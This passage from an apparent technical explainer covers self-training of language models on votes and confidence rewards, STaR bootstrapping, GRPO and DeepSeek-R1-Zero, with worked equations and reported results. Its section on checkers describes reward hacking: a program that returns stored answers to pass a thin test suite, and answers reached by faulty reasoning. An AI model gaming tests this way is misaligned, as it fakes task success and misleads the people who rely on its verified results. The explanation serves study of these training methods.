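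where $\bar\theta$ is a copy of the weights that the update leaves alone. If the student begins the cookie problem with "4 +", a teacher that has the solution in view will probably prefer "4 ×" at that point. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, where a vote gives one number per attempt. But if $c$ is a solution that a person wrote or the output of a test suite, the decisive information came from outside, and only the teaching is the model's own.

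### Why the favoured answer grows

Training on votes has an effect that simple algebra can show. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the model ends with answer $a$ and $r(a)$ the reward for it. Reinforcement learning often maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model:

$$\max_{p'}\;\sum_a p'(a)\,r(a)-b\sum_a p'(a)\log\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

The new probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p'(a)$ to zero gives

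$$r(a)-b\log\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}-b-\lambda=0$$

and therefore

$$p'(a)\;\propto\;p(a)\,e^{r(a)/b}$$

With voting, $r$ is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the rest. Suppose $b=1$ and the model gives the most common answer with probability 0.60. That answer's weight grows to $0.60\times2.718=1.63$ while the others keep their combined 0.40, so its new probability is $1.63/2.03\approx0.80$. Each round multiplies its odds by $e$, so its probability rises to 0.92 after the second round and 0.97 after the third. An answer that started at 0.30 falls to 0.15 after the first round and 0.06 after the second.

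This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the favourite is right, the model becomes reliably right, but if the correct answer was the one at 0.30, the model almost never gives it after training. Researchers call this process sharpening because it moves probability onto answers the model already favours.

Even so, sharpening can raise a test score without any outside information. For example, a model might face 100 problems with two possible answers each, and give the answer it finds more likely 60 percent of the time on every problem. If the more likely answer is right on 70 of the problems, the model's expected score starts at $0.7\times60+0.3\times40=54$ percent. Full sharpening makes the model always give the more likely answer, which raises its score to 70 percent, the accuracy of its majority vote. If the more likely answer is right on only 30 problems, the same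 training lowers the score from 46 percent to 30.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that repeated training on votes drives the probability of the most common answer to 1, provided that the same answer stays the most common and every update makes some progress. They checked this on four problems with 1,024 attempts at each step. The most common answer's share of the attempts rose from between 7 and 15 percent at the start to at least 98.5 percent after 50 steps. They give a similar but less complete argument for most confidence rewards. The formula is an idealisation, because a real update goes only part of the way to $p'$ and their standard training runs leave out the penalty.

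The proof treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, which is probably how TTRL can beat the ceiling in the 100-problem example. He et al. report that before TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 1,024 attempts per question was right 50.8 percent of the time. After training, a single attempt was right 68.1 percent of the time. (They label the test as the 2024 AIME, but the trained scores are the ones Zuo et al. give for the AMC, an easier competition.) Training on one problem evidently changed the model's most common answers to others.

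### How long the gains last

Zuo and colleagues suggested that their method could enable "unbounded lifelong learning". The 2026 study by He and colleagues, which has several of the same authors, tested the method's limits and found that it usually goes wrong.

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. One run based its reward on the answer key and the other on the vote. They measured accuracy on two years of the AIME and one of the AMC, averaging over 32 answers to each question. Early on, the run using the vote scored as well as the run using the key, or slightly better. Later, its test accuracy fell while its training reward kept rising, so the reward alone would not have revealed the decline. Reward accuracy, the share of attempts on which the vote and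 the key agreed, also fell.

He et al. ran the same comparison with four confidence rewards. Rewarding the probability of the whole attempt made answers too short, because every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Two entropy rewards led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained with voting or with Zhao et al.'s confidence measure declined most slowly. Even with the most stable settings He et al. could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

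Sharpening alone would leave accuracy at the level of the original votes. In the worst runs, though, reward accuracy collapsed to below 1 percent, which can happen only if the model agrees with itself on a wrong answer to nearly every problem. The training must have damaged answers that used to be right. A model that wrote the same number under every question would earn the full reward, so it is easier to earn reward by learning to agree with itself than by learning to solve the problems. According to He and colleagues, *No Free Lunch* (2025) attributes the early gains to learning the expected answer format and the later losses to suppressing the uncertain linking words that support reasoning.

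The timing of the collapse depended heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, failed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning text kept its reward accuracy above 80 percent throughout. Larger models weren't safer; the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 failed sooner than the 1.7-billion-weight version. He and colleagues conclude that stability depends on how well a model's confidence matched correctness before training. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key.

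They propose the collapse step as a test for choosing base models that takes little compute. They say it needs no answer key, but they define collapse by reward accuracy, which compares the vote with the key. Finding the collapse step by that definition therefore requires the answers, even though the training doesn't.

Engineering choices changed the time of collapse a great deal, though they mostly preserved the order in which the models failed. The claim that the starting model, and not engineering, sets the time is therefore also too strong. With 32 attempts per problem, the main model failed within 180 steps. With 16 it failed within 220, and with eight or fewer it lasted the full pass. More attempts give a better estimate of the favourite, but they also push the model towards it faster. Splitting each batch into updates on one problem at a time caused failure within 20 steps. Training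 on Zhao and colleagues' confidence measure stayed stable for every number of attempts that He and colleagues tried, but it brought little improvement.

### Why small sets of problems are safer

To see the effect on single problems, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 problems for 100 passes, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and only its confidence grew. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

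They then trained on random subsets of the large set for 600 updates each. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Their explanation is that a model can come to agree with itself on 32 problems by making small changes that affect little else, but to agree with itself on thousands, it has to change how it answers generally. The model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. TTRL fits this pattern, since a test such as the AIME has only 30 questions.

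In one version of the experiment, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model became certain of the wrong answers, yet its scores on the AIME and the AMC rose. The pseudo-labels can't have taught it any correct mathematics. The gain presumably came from something more general, such as a steadier style of answering, so a rise in test scores isn't necessarily evidence that the verdicts were good. "Safe" here means only that the model doesn't collapse, and it can still memorize wrong answers.

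Other researchers have tried to make majority voting more reliable. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote discards all information about the losing answers, one of which may well be right on a hard problem. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong and uses negative labels to rule out others. This helps when errors are scattered, but a strong consensus can also be wrong. The wrong answers that won the vote in He and colleagues' 32 problems each had more than 40 percent of the attempts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a popular wrong answer gaining votes round after round, and uses a software tool to check answers before they count. This can break the cycle because the tool provides evidence from outside the model. There is still no general theory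 of when majority-vote labels can be trusted, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### When judging is easier than answering

A vote only counts answers. A model that grades its own attempts might do better, if it can recognise a right answer that it seldom produces. Yuda Song and colleagues measured this in 2024 by letting a model filter its own attempts. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the attempts the model keeps minus the accuracy of all its attempts. If a share $g$ of the attempts is right, and the model accepts right attempts with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, then

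$$\text{gap}=\frac{g\,t}{g\,t+(1-g)f}-g$$

Suppose 30 percent of the attempts are right, and the model accepts 80 percent of the right ones ($t = 0.8$) and 40 percent of the wrong ones ($f = 0.4$). Then 46 percent of the accepted attempts are right, a gap of 16 points over the unfiltered attempts. The gap is positive when $t$ is larger than $f$ and zero when they are equal.

The accuracy of a model's verdicts can be misleading. A model that answers 10 percent of the questions correctly could reject every attempt and be right 90 percent of the time, without identifying one good answer. Wrong answers also differ in how hard they are to reject. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that a model will reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". In self-training, the model itself found the wrong answers plausible, so they tend to be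 hard to reject, as "London" is.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap between producing an answer and judging it: computation, factual knowledge and taste. Checking a completed sudoku takes less computation than solving it, and recognising a name is easier than recalling it. A model may also rate a better writer's prose above its own without being able to match it, though no one can measure that objectively. Some tasks have no obvious shortcut for checking. To check the answer 6 to the cookie problem, a model more or less has to solve the problem again, and if it misread the question the first time, it may well do so again.

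Davidson and colleagues traced how the gap between recognising and producing an answer arises for facts. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and when training moved on to unrelated facts, recognition faded more slowly than recall. But when a fact changed, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one, so they couldn't judge between the two. Commercial models showed the same stages. They could both recall and recognise facts about well-documented events, but could do neither for obscure facts such as old lottery numbers.

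He and colleagues tested self-grading on Countdown, a task where answers are much easier to check than to find. A player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 24 from 2, 5 and 7. There are up to 192 ways to arrange three numbers with two operations and brackets, but checking that $(5+7)\times2$ is 24 takes only two arithmetic steps. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 such puzzles. Each model proposed an expression, then graded it true or false under a separate prompt, and the grade served as the reward.

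This worked much better than an entropy reward. The grades became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own leniency, but then they recovered, and the true success rate rose throughout. A version of the smaller model that had learned to follow instructions started above 60 percent and finished above 80. The base version succeeded with only one of two grading prompts. He and colleagues class this reward as external, along with compilers and proof checkers, but the label doesn't quite fit because the model still gives the verdict and can get it wrong. A few lines of code could have checked this puzzle perfectly, so the experiment shows only that a model can be a good enough judge when judging is easy.

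### Compared with true labels

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, asked how much a model loses by grading itself. They gave the model only Knights and Knaves puzzles without answers, and no outside checker or teacher. In these puzzles, some people always tell the truth, the rest always lie, and the solver works out who is who from their statements. Every puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes a puzzle harder.

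The models were Google's Gemma 3 at three sizes. Each wrote several solutions and graded each one many times. A solution counted as good if a set share of the grades, usually 60 to 80 percent, called it correct, and as bad if the same share called it wrong. Good and bad solutions then formed pairs for DPO. For comparison, the same procedure ran with true solutions in place of the grades. The table gives the accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people, in percent, using the best threshold for self-grading:

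| Gemma 3 model and training | Before training | Own verdicts | True labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion weights, one round | 7.8 | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion, one round | 31.0 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| 4 billion, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 31.0 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| 12 billion, one round | 47.5 | 51.1 | 53.6 |

The smallest model could hardly judge solutions, and at most thresholds self-grading made it worse. The middle one gained a lot but still fell well short of training with true labels. The largest came closest when it could also revise a solution after a bad grade and learn from the pair of versions. It then reached 52.8 percent, compared with 53.6 percent for training with true labels, although the true-label run only selected among solutions and did not revise them. It is not known whether even larger models would close the gap.

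Each round of training helped less than the last. Over three rounds on the same easy puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter model went from 31.0 percent to 40.7, 43.3 and 44.1 percent, gains of 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. The model became a better judge after the first round, which is the kind of feedback recursive self-improvement needs, but this wasn't nearly enough to keep the gains from shrinking.

Gains on ordinary mathematics, where the training problems included proofs and open questions, were small from the start. The same model went from 75.8 to 77.4 percent on MATH-500 and didn't improve on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one, but they haven't ruled out a mismatch between the training problems and the tests.

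### Bringing out what a model can already do

Self-training is usually defended as useful even if it teaches a model nothing new. Pretraining leaves a model with abilities that it uses unreliably, and making them reliable helps its users a lot. Qi and colleagues come close to this view when they describe self-improvement as turning a model's hidden ability to check answers into a training signal. In their experiments, the accuracy of single attempts rose, but the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right barely changed.

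Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on its own confidence, using competition problems without answers. Before training, the model mostly produced repetitive text and solved 0.2 percent of GSM8K. Afterwards it solved 71.1 percent, compared with 74.7 percent when trained with an answer key. The competition problems are unlikely to have taught it school arithmetic. It almost certainly could do the arithmetic already and needed to learn to write out a coherent answer. Training on votes also saves computation later, because one attempt can then do as well as a vote over dozens.

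But that example also suggests that some of the largest gains are easy to get in other ways. Ordinary instruction training can teach a model to give coherent answers when it couldn't before. Qi and colleagues started from models that already had such training, and these had little left to gain on general mathematics. Their puzzle results are better evidence for the defence, since the models could already follow instructions and still improved by about ten points.

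Self-training may also reduce the number of true labels a developer needs. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained first on easy puzzles, using its own verdicts as labels, and then on harder ones with true labels. It reached 53.3 percent, the same as with true labels at both stages. Measuring how much the first stage contributed would require a run with only the second.

The defence is much weaker for training models whose work people can no longer evaluate, which is the use Zhao and colleagues look forward to. The reward can rise either because training has brought out ability or because the model has grown more confident in its mistakes, and He and colleagues detected the collapse by comparing the model's answers with ones it had never seen. A developer who self-trains a model on unanswered questions should set aside some answered ones, test the model on them regularly, and stop when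 the score falls.

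## Bootstrapping and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

A developer who has the answers to a set of questions can use them both to test a model and to select which of its attempts to train it on. The model still writes all of the reasoning, as in self-training, but its results are checked with an answer key or a test suite instead of by the model itself.

### Training on the attempts that succeed

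The simplest way to do this is bootstrapping: sample attempts, keep those that a verifier accepts, train on them, and repeat with the improved model. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used it to get GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, to reason in writing before it answered. They had thousands of questions with answers but hardly any written reasoning. Their method has five steps:

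1. Put about ten worked examples in front of each training question, so that the model continues in the same style.
2. Let the model write one piece of reasoning and an answer for every question.
3. Keep the attempts whose answers match the key and discard the others.
4. Return to the questions that the model got wrong, this time with the correct answer marked, and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Keep the reasoning if it ends in the right answer, and delete the mark.
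5. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then go back to step 2 with the new model.

In step 4, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization, the model sees the correct answer to a question it got wrong and explains why that answer is correct. Without this step, the model gets no training signal from questions it always gets wrong, so it stops improving once it stops solving new ones. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options include a mouth, a fruit basket and a grocery cart. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model only has to explain that a cart holds groceries before the checkout. It then trains on that explanation as if it had found the answer unaided.

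They tested the method on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, only worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without the retry | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with the retry | 72.5 | 10.7 |

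On CommonsenseQA, this nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger and scored 73.0 percent. The retry helped much less on GSM8K, where it added reasoning for only 0.5 percent of the training questions.

Addition shows most clearly how the rounds build on each other. With worked examples alone, GPT-J got fewer than 1 percent of two-digit sums right. Trained without the retry, it learned sums roughly in order of length, and stayed poor at each length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. Once the model could add short numbers, it could produce correct attempts at longer ones, which the original model almost never did. The retry let it learn several lengths at once, and after 16 rounds it got 89.5 percent of sums of up to five digits right. The method needs a model that sometimes succeeds at the start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't bootstrap even on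 addition.

"Bootstrapping" has other meanings in statistics and reinforcement learning. In statistics, it means drawing many new samples, with replacement, from one set of data to see how much an estimate would vary. In value learning, the branch of reinforcement learning that predicts future reward, it means adjusting a network's prediction towards a later prediction by the same network. For example, a chess program that rates a position at 0.5 and the next position at 0.7 moves the first rating towards 0.7 before the game is over. This is closer to self-training than STaR is, because the network's own estimate serves as the target, while STaR checks the model's answers against an answer key.

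### Why this counts as reinforcement learning

STaR looks like ordinary fine-tuning on a filtered set of texts, but it is also a form of reinforcement learning. Let $r(a)$ be 1 if attempt $a$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. The model's pass rate on a problem $q$ is then

$$P_\theta(q)=\sum_a p_\theta(a\mid q)\,r(a)$$

To raise the pass rate, training should follow its gradient. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$,

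$$\nabla P_\theta(q)=\sum_a p_\theta(a\mid q)\,r(a)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(a\mid q)\;\approx\;\frac1N\sum_{\text{accepted }a_i}\nabla\log p_\theta(a_i\mid q)$$

where the last expression replaces the sum over all possible attempts with $N$ sampled ones. Rejected attempts have $r=0$ and drop out. What remains is the gradient for fine-tuning on the accepted attempts, so a small step of such fine-tuning is a policy gradient step with a 0/1 reward. (A "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses what to do, which here means the model's distribution over attempts.) Zelikman and colleagues make this argument themselves and add that STaR only approximates the gradient. It takes the model's most likely attempt instead of random samples, and it makes many updates on the same batch.

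### More attempts per problem

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to much larger models, Google's PaLM 2 family. Its method, ReST-EM, drops the retry and samples many attempts at each problem instead. The researchers sampled 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 64 at each of 2,342 introductory programming problems, and checked the programs with test cases. To keep easy problems from supplying most of the accepted attempts, they kept at most ten per problem. As in STaR, they fine-tuned from the original model in every round.

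"EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that builds a target distribution and then fits a model to it. With a 0/1 reward, the target is

$$p^*(a\mid q)=\frac{p_\theta(a\mid q)\,r(a)}{P_\theta(q)}$$

Filtering draws samples from the model's own distribution with the wrong attempts removed. If training fit this distribution perfectly, a second round would add nothing, because the model would already succeed on every attempt at any training problem it could solve at all. In practice, the fit is imperfect, and developers mostly care about new problems.

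On new MATH problems, the smaller PaLM 2 model gained 5.9 points and the larger one 6.3. The larger model reached 41.0 percent after the second round and 41.9 after the third. A single round with three times as many attempts per problem reached 40.3 percent, so repeating the loop helped only slightly. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct (pass@$k$) rose for every $k$ tested, usually most for a single attempt. In programming, the second round lowered the test score while the training score kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to a small set of problems.

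Singh and colleagues also compared accepted attempts with human demonstrations. For about 5,000 MATH questions, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on one human solution per question and another on one accepted attempt per question. The copy trained on accepted attempts did better, which they think is because such attempts are closer to what the model already writes. The result suggests human solutions are less necessary than one might expect, though people still supplied the questions and the answers used to decide which attempts to accept.

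### GRPO

Bootstrapping discards failed attempts, but reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) also trains on them. It raises the probability of attempts that a verifier accepts and lowers the probability of the rest. RLVR often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm mentioned earlier for confidence rewards. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

For each problem, the model writes a group of $G$ attempts and the verifier gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

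$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, called the advantage, sets the direction and strength of the update for that attempt. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. The rarer outcome always gets the stronger push:

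| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

As under the simpler update rule, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all correct or all wrong. The rewards in such a group also have a standard deviation of zero, so the version of the formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Such groups are common when a problem is very hard. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will fail all eight attempts in a group 92 percent of the time, and all sixteen 85 percent of the time. Larger groups therefore waste fewer problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*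 (2025) gives a related reason to use larger groups, which is that GRPO values an attempt only by comparing it with others at the same problem.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each problem counts. With large groups, the average update is the gradient of the pass rate $P$, divided by $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$. For the same gradient, a problem with a pass rate of 1 or 99 percent gets about five times the weight of one at 50 percent.

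The full algorithm adds two safeguards against moving the model too far. It maximises

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\Big],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{p_\theta(a_i\mid q)}{p_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid q)}$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the attempts. The ratio $\rho_i$ starts at 1 and grows as training makes attempt $i$ more likely. Once it passes $1+\varepsilon$, the clipped term stops rewarding further increases for a correct attempt. The last term penalises distance from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, with a strength set by $\beta$.

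GRPO's main practical advantage is that it needs no second network. The older standard, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a value model, usually about as large as the language model, to predict the final reward from a partial attempt. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is hard when the language model may later revise what it has written. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two algorithms on MATH. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting that mixes the value model's later predictions into the training target (bootstrapping in the value-learning sense). It came close to GRPO when the engineers changed the setting to count only the actual reward.

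For one very small update, RLVR and bootstrapping push the model in the same direction on average. Because probabilities add up to 1, $\sum_a p_\theta(a\mid q)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(a\mid q)=0$, so subtracting the mean reward doesn't change the expected gradient. With only eight attempts, though, the updates differ because GRPO directly lowers the probability of the six wrong attempts in the example, while bootstrapping trains only on the two right ones.

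The methods also differ in when they sample. STaR and ReST-EM collect a large set of attempts from a frozen model, fine-tune on it, and only then sample again. RLVR updates the model continuously and keeps sampling from the current or a very recent version, so the mistakes that training corrects change as the model does. Bootstrapping lacks this continuous adjustment, but Singh and colleagues point out that separating sampling from training makes bootstrapping easier to use with very large models.

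Self-training can also use GRPO, and then it differs from RLVR only in the source of the reward. In the group of sixteen attempts at the cookie problem, nine gave the wrong answer, 4.5, and seven gave the right one, 6. If a majority vote determines the reward, each wrong attempt has an advantage of +0.88 and each right one −1.13. Using the answer key instead, with the same algorithm and attempts, reverses the signs, so each wrong attempt has −0.88 and each right one +1.13.

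### How much information a verdict carries

The model writes every attempt it trains on, so new information about which answers are right has to come through the verifier. A pass/fail verdict doesn't carry much. If attempts pass with probability $p$, a verdict carries at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At $p=0.25$, a pass is worth $\log_2 4=2$ bits and a failure 0.415 bits, so the average is $0.25\times2+0.75\times0.415\approx0.81$. Eight verdicts at that pass rate carry at most 6.5 bits. The maximum is 1 bit per verdict, at $p=0.5$, and at $p=0.01$ the figure is only 0.08. These are upper limits, because a verdict that one could have predicted from the attempt itself carries less.

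A vote adds nothing by this measure, because anyone with the attempts can work out the winner. Under either method, the problems come from outside the model but don't include answers.

The limit applies only to what the verdicts can add, and gains in score can have other sources. Some models have improved even with random rewards, which carry no information about the answers. A verdict can also have a large effect despite carrying little information. If a model already has two ways of reading a type of problem, one bit can be enough to choose between them, and that choice may then apply to thousands of similar problems.

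Written feedback can carry far more information than a pass or a fail. A comment that the third step divides by the wrong number points to the mistake, whereas a reward of 0 leaves the model to find it by trial and error. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) arranges training methods by how far they compress such feedback, from those that train on the full text of a critique to those that reduce it to a single number. If a model writes the critique, it can miss the same mistakes that the model being trained can't see. The output of a test suite avoids that problem, though a model may still misread what caused an error.

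### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known test of how much a base model can improve from verdicts alone. Guo, Yang and colleagues described it in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, September 2025). They started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They skipped fine-tuning on demonstrations because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

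Each update used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 512 attempts. The reward gave equal weight to getting the correct result and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. Training lasted 10,400 updates. To save time, the system generated 8,192 attempts at once and split them across the next 16 updates, so most attempts came from a slightly older version of the model than the one being updated.

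By the end of training, R1-Zero scored 77.9 percent on the AIME with single attempts and 86.7 percent with a vote over 16 attempts, well above the average human competitor. Training produced about 5.3 million correctness verdicts, which at one bit each contain at most 0.67 megabytes of information. The base model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, so most of what R1-Zero knew must have come from pretraining.

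The attempts also grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although the model was not rewarded for length. The model checked its work more often and tried more alternatives. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in these passages. Guo and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and present it as evidence that the model developed its own strategies.

A simpler explanation fits most of the evidence. Attempts that recheck a calculation are right more often, so the reward makes rechecking more common even if the base model rarely did it. *DeepSeek-R1* supports this explanation in its appendix, where it reports that the base model's training data contained a large amount of reasoning text, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Engineers also influenced response length. After 8,200 updates, they doubled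 the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning for a similar reason. Its base model had learned from both, and the reward didn't depend on which language it used. For the full R1, DeepSeek added a reward that increased with the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. R1-Zero was also a poor general assistant. It scored 24.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to everyday requests, compared with 87.6 percent for the finished R1.

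### What people supplied

Guo and colleagues' phrase "pure reinforcement learning" refers to the absence of demonstrations after pretraining. Besides the algorithm, prompt template and reward rules already mentioned, people supplied the problems and the means of checking them. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It also lists 8,000 real software bugs, each with tests that a correct repair must pass. Programs generated some of the logic problems, but people wrote those programs.

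DeepSeek left mathematical proofs off the list because it is hard to tell whether they are correct, so the choice of verifier determined which kind of mathematics the model practised.

In pretraining, the base model also learned from human writing on web pages and in e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't add these answers on purpose, but accepts that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

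People were again directly involved in the step from R1-Zero to R1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, another model imitated their rewrites to produce many more, and people checked the results. The first version trained on this text followed instructions better than R1-Zero but scored 59.0 percent on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the dataset's small size. Further reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0 percent, and the finished model reached 79.8.

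Guo and colleagues expect machines trained in this way to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate, however hard people find it. One reason to doubt this is that GRPO produces no update from a group of attempts that all fail. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, only about one group of 16 in 62,500 contains a success. In that case, the model needs both a good verifier and easier problems that raise its pass rate on the hard one, as short sums did for long ones in STaR.

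### RLVR in 2026

Companies already train models against fixed evaluators, according to the July 2026 survey by Chen, Wang and Qu. But frontier companies publish only part of their methods, so outsiders cannot say with confidence how much of a leading model's ability comes from RLVR.

The published evidence shows where the method fits. Chen, Wang and Qu rank sources of feedback by reliability, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked sources. DeepSeek's mixture for R1 fits this ranking because it uses learned judges only where rules and tests can't check the output. Such a mixture makes sense for any company that wants one model for both work that rules and tests can check and work that they can't.

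Verification must also be fast, because GRPO needs thousands of answers checked per hour, and the tests for a large software project can take a long time to run. For this reason, DeepSeek did relatively little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 improved little over the earlier DeepSeek-V3 on those tasks. The company proposed running the tests in the background while training continued.

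### When the checker accepts the wrong thing

An attempt can satisfy the verifier without doing the task, and training then makes such attempts more likely. Suppose a programming problem asks for a function that sorts any list, but the test suite contains only three lists. A program that returns stored answers for those three passes every test, and GRPO gives it the same advantage as a program that really sorts. This is reward hacking, and it can happen without a faulty learned judge, because tests that work as written can still cover too few cases.

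Right answers with bad reasoning are a milder form of the same problem. If a model knows the answer to 20 percent of a set of five-option multiple-choice questions and guesses the rest at random, it gets 36 percent right. Guesses make up 16 of those 36 points, so about 44 percent of the accepted attempts contain reasoning that had nothing to do with the answer. Zelikman and colleagues found such cases among their accepted attempts on CommonsenseQA. Some asserted that the right option had the property the question asked about, without explaining why.

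More random sampling produced more correct answers, but also more that the model had reached by faulty steps, and on addition problems the written working drifted into nonsense. Letting the model retry with the answer shown carries a similar risk, since it is easy to invent an argument for a known conclusion. Singh and colleagues left this step out of ReST-EM after early trials in which it substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning.

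Developers can make verifiers stricter. For the programming problems in R1's first fine-tuning set, DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate test inputs, including very large and deliberately awkward ones. The company threw out tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed flaws in known wrong solutions. The remaining tests should catch most ordinary mistakes, but a model in training can make errors that no earlier wrong solution contained, and the tests are less likely to catch those.

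Guo and colleagues describe scaling up reinforcement learning as an open challenge for tasks that have no verifier, such as writing. For these tasks, they relied on human-annotated data and the short period of reinforcement learning described earlier.

### Rise and collapse under a verifiable reward

Training can also fail when tests judge the answers and the problems stay the same. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, on competitive programming problems. Lin used a pass-or-fail reward and REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that doesn't compare attempts within a group. In one run of the larger model, the share of attempts that passed rose from 25 to 81 percent within 50 updates, then fell to nearly zero by update 200.

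That run used a single random seed, and Lin presents it only as an illustration of the pattern. The main experiments chain ten training runs of 20 updates each, with three to five seeds per method. At the end of the chain, the larger model passed 11.8 percent of the time on average with REINFORCE and 20.7 percent with GRPO. GRPO did better because the model kept more of its gains from one run to the next. Within each run, both algorithms still ended about 17 points below the peak. Penalties for moving too far from earlier weights did not prevent the collapse either.

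Lin thinks early updates strengthen useful behaviour from pretraining, while later ones narrow the model to brittle patterns that happened to earn reward. This is plausible but incomplete, because a pattern that stops passing the tests also stops earning reward. Unstable updates could also contribute. Once nearly every attempt fails, the model has hardly any signal left to recover from.

Unlike the collapse in He and colleagues' experiments with votes, this one shows up in the reward, so a developer can notice it and go back to the best version. Lin tried this by starting each new run from the best version of the previous one and stopping it three updates after the point where the previous run had peaked. With REINFORCE, this raised the final average to 22.2 percent. With GRPO, two of three seeds improved, but the third collapsed in the final run and pulled the average down to 17.0 percent.

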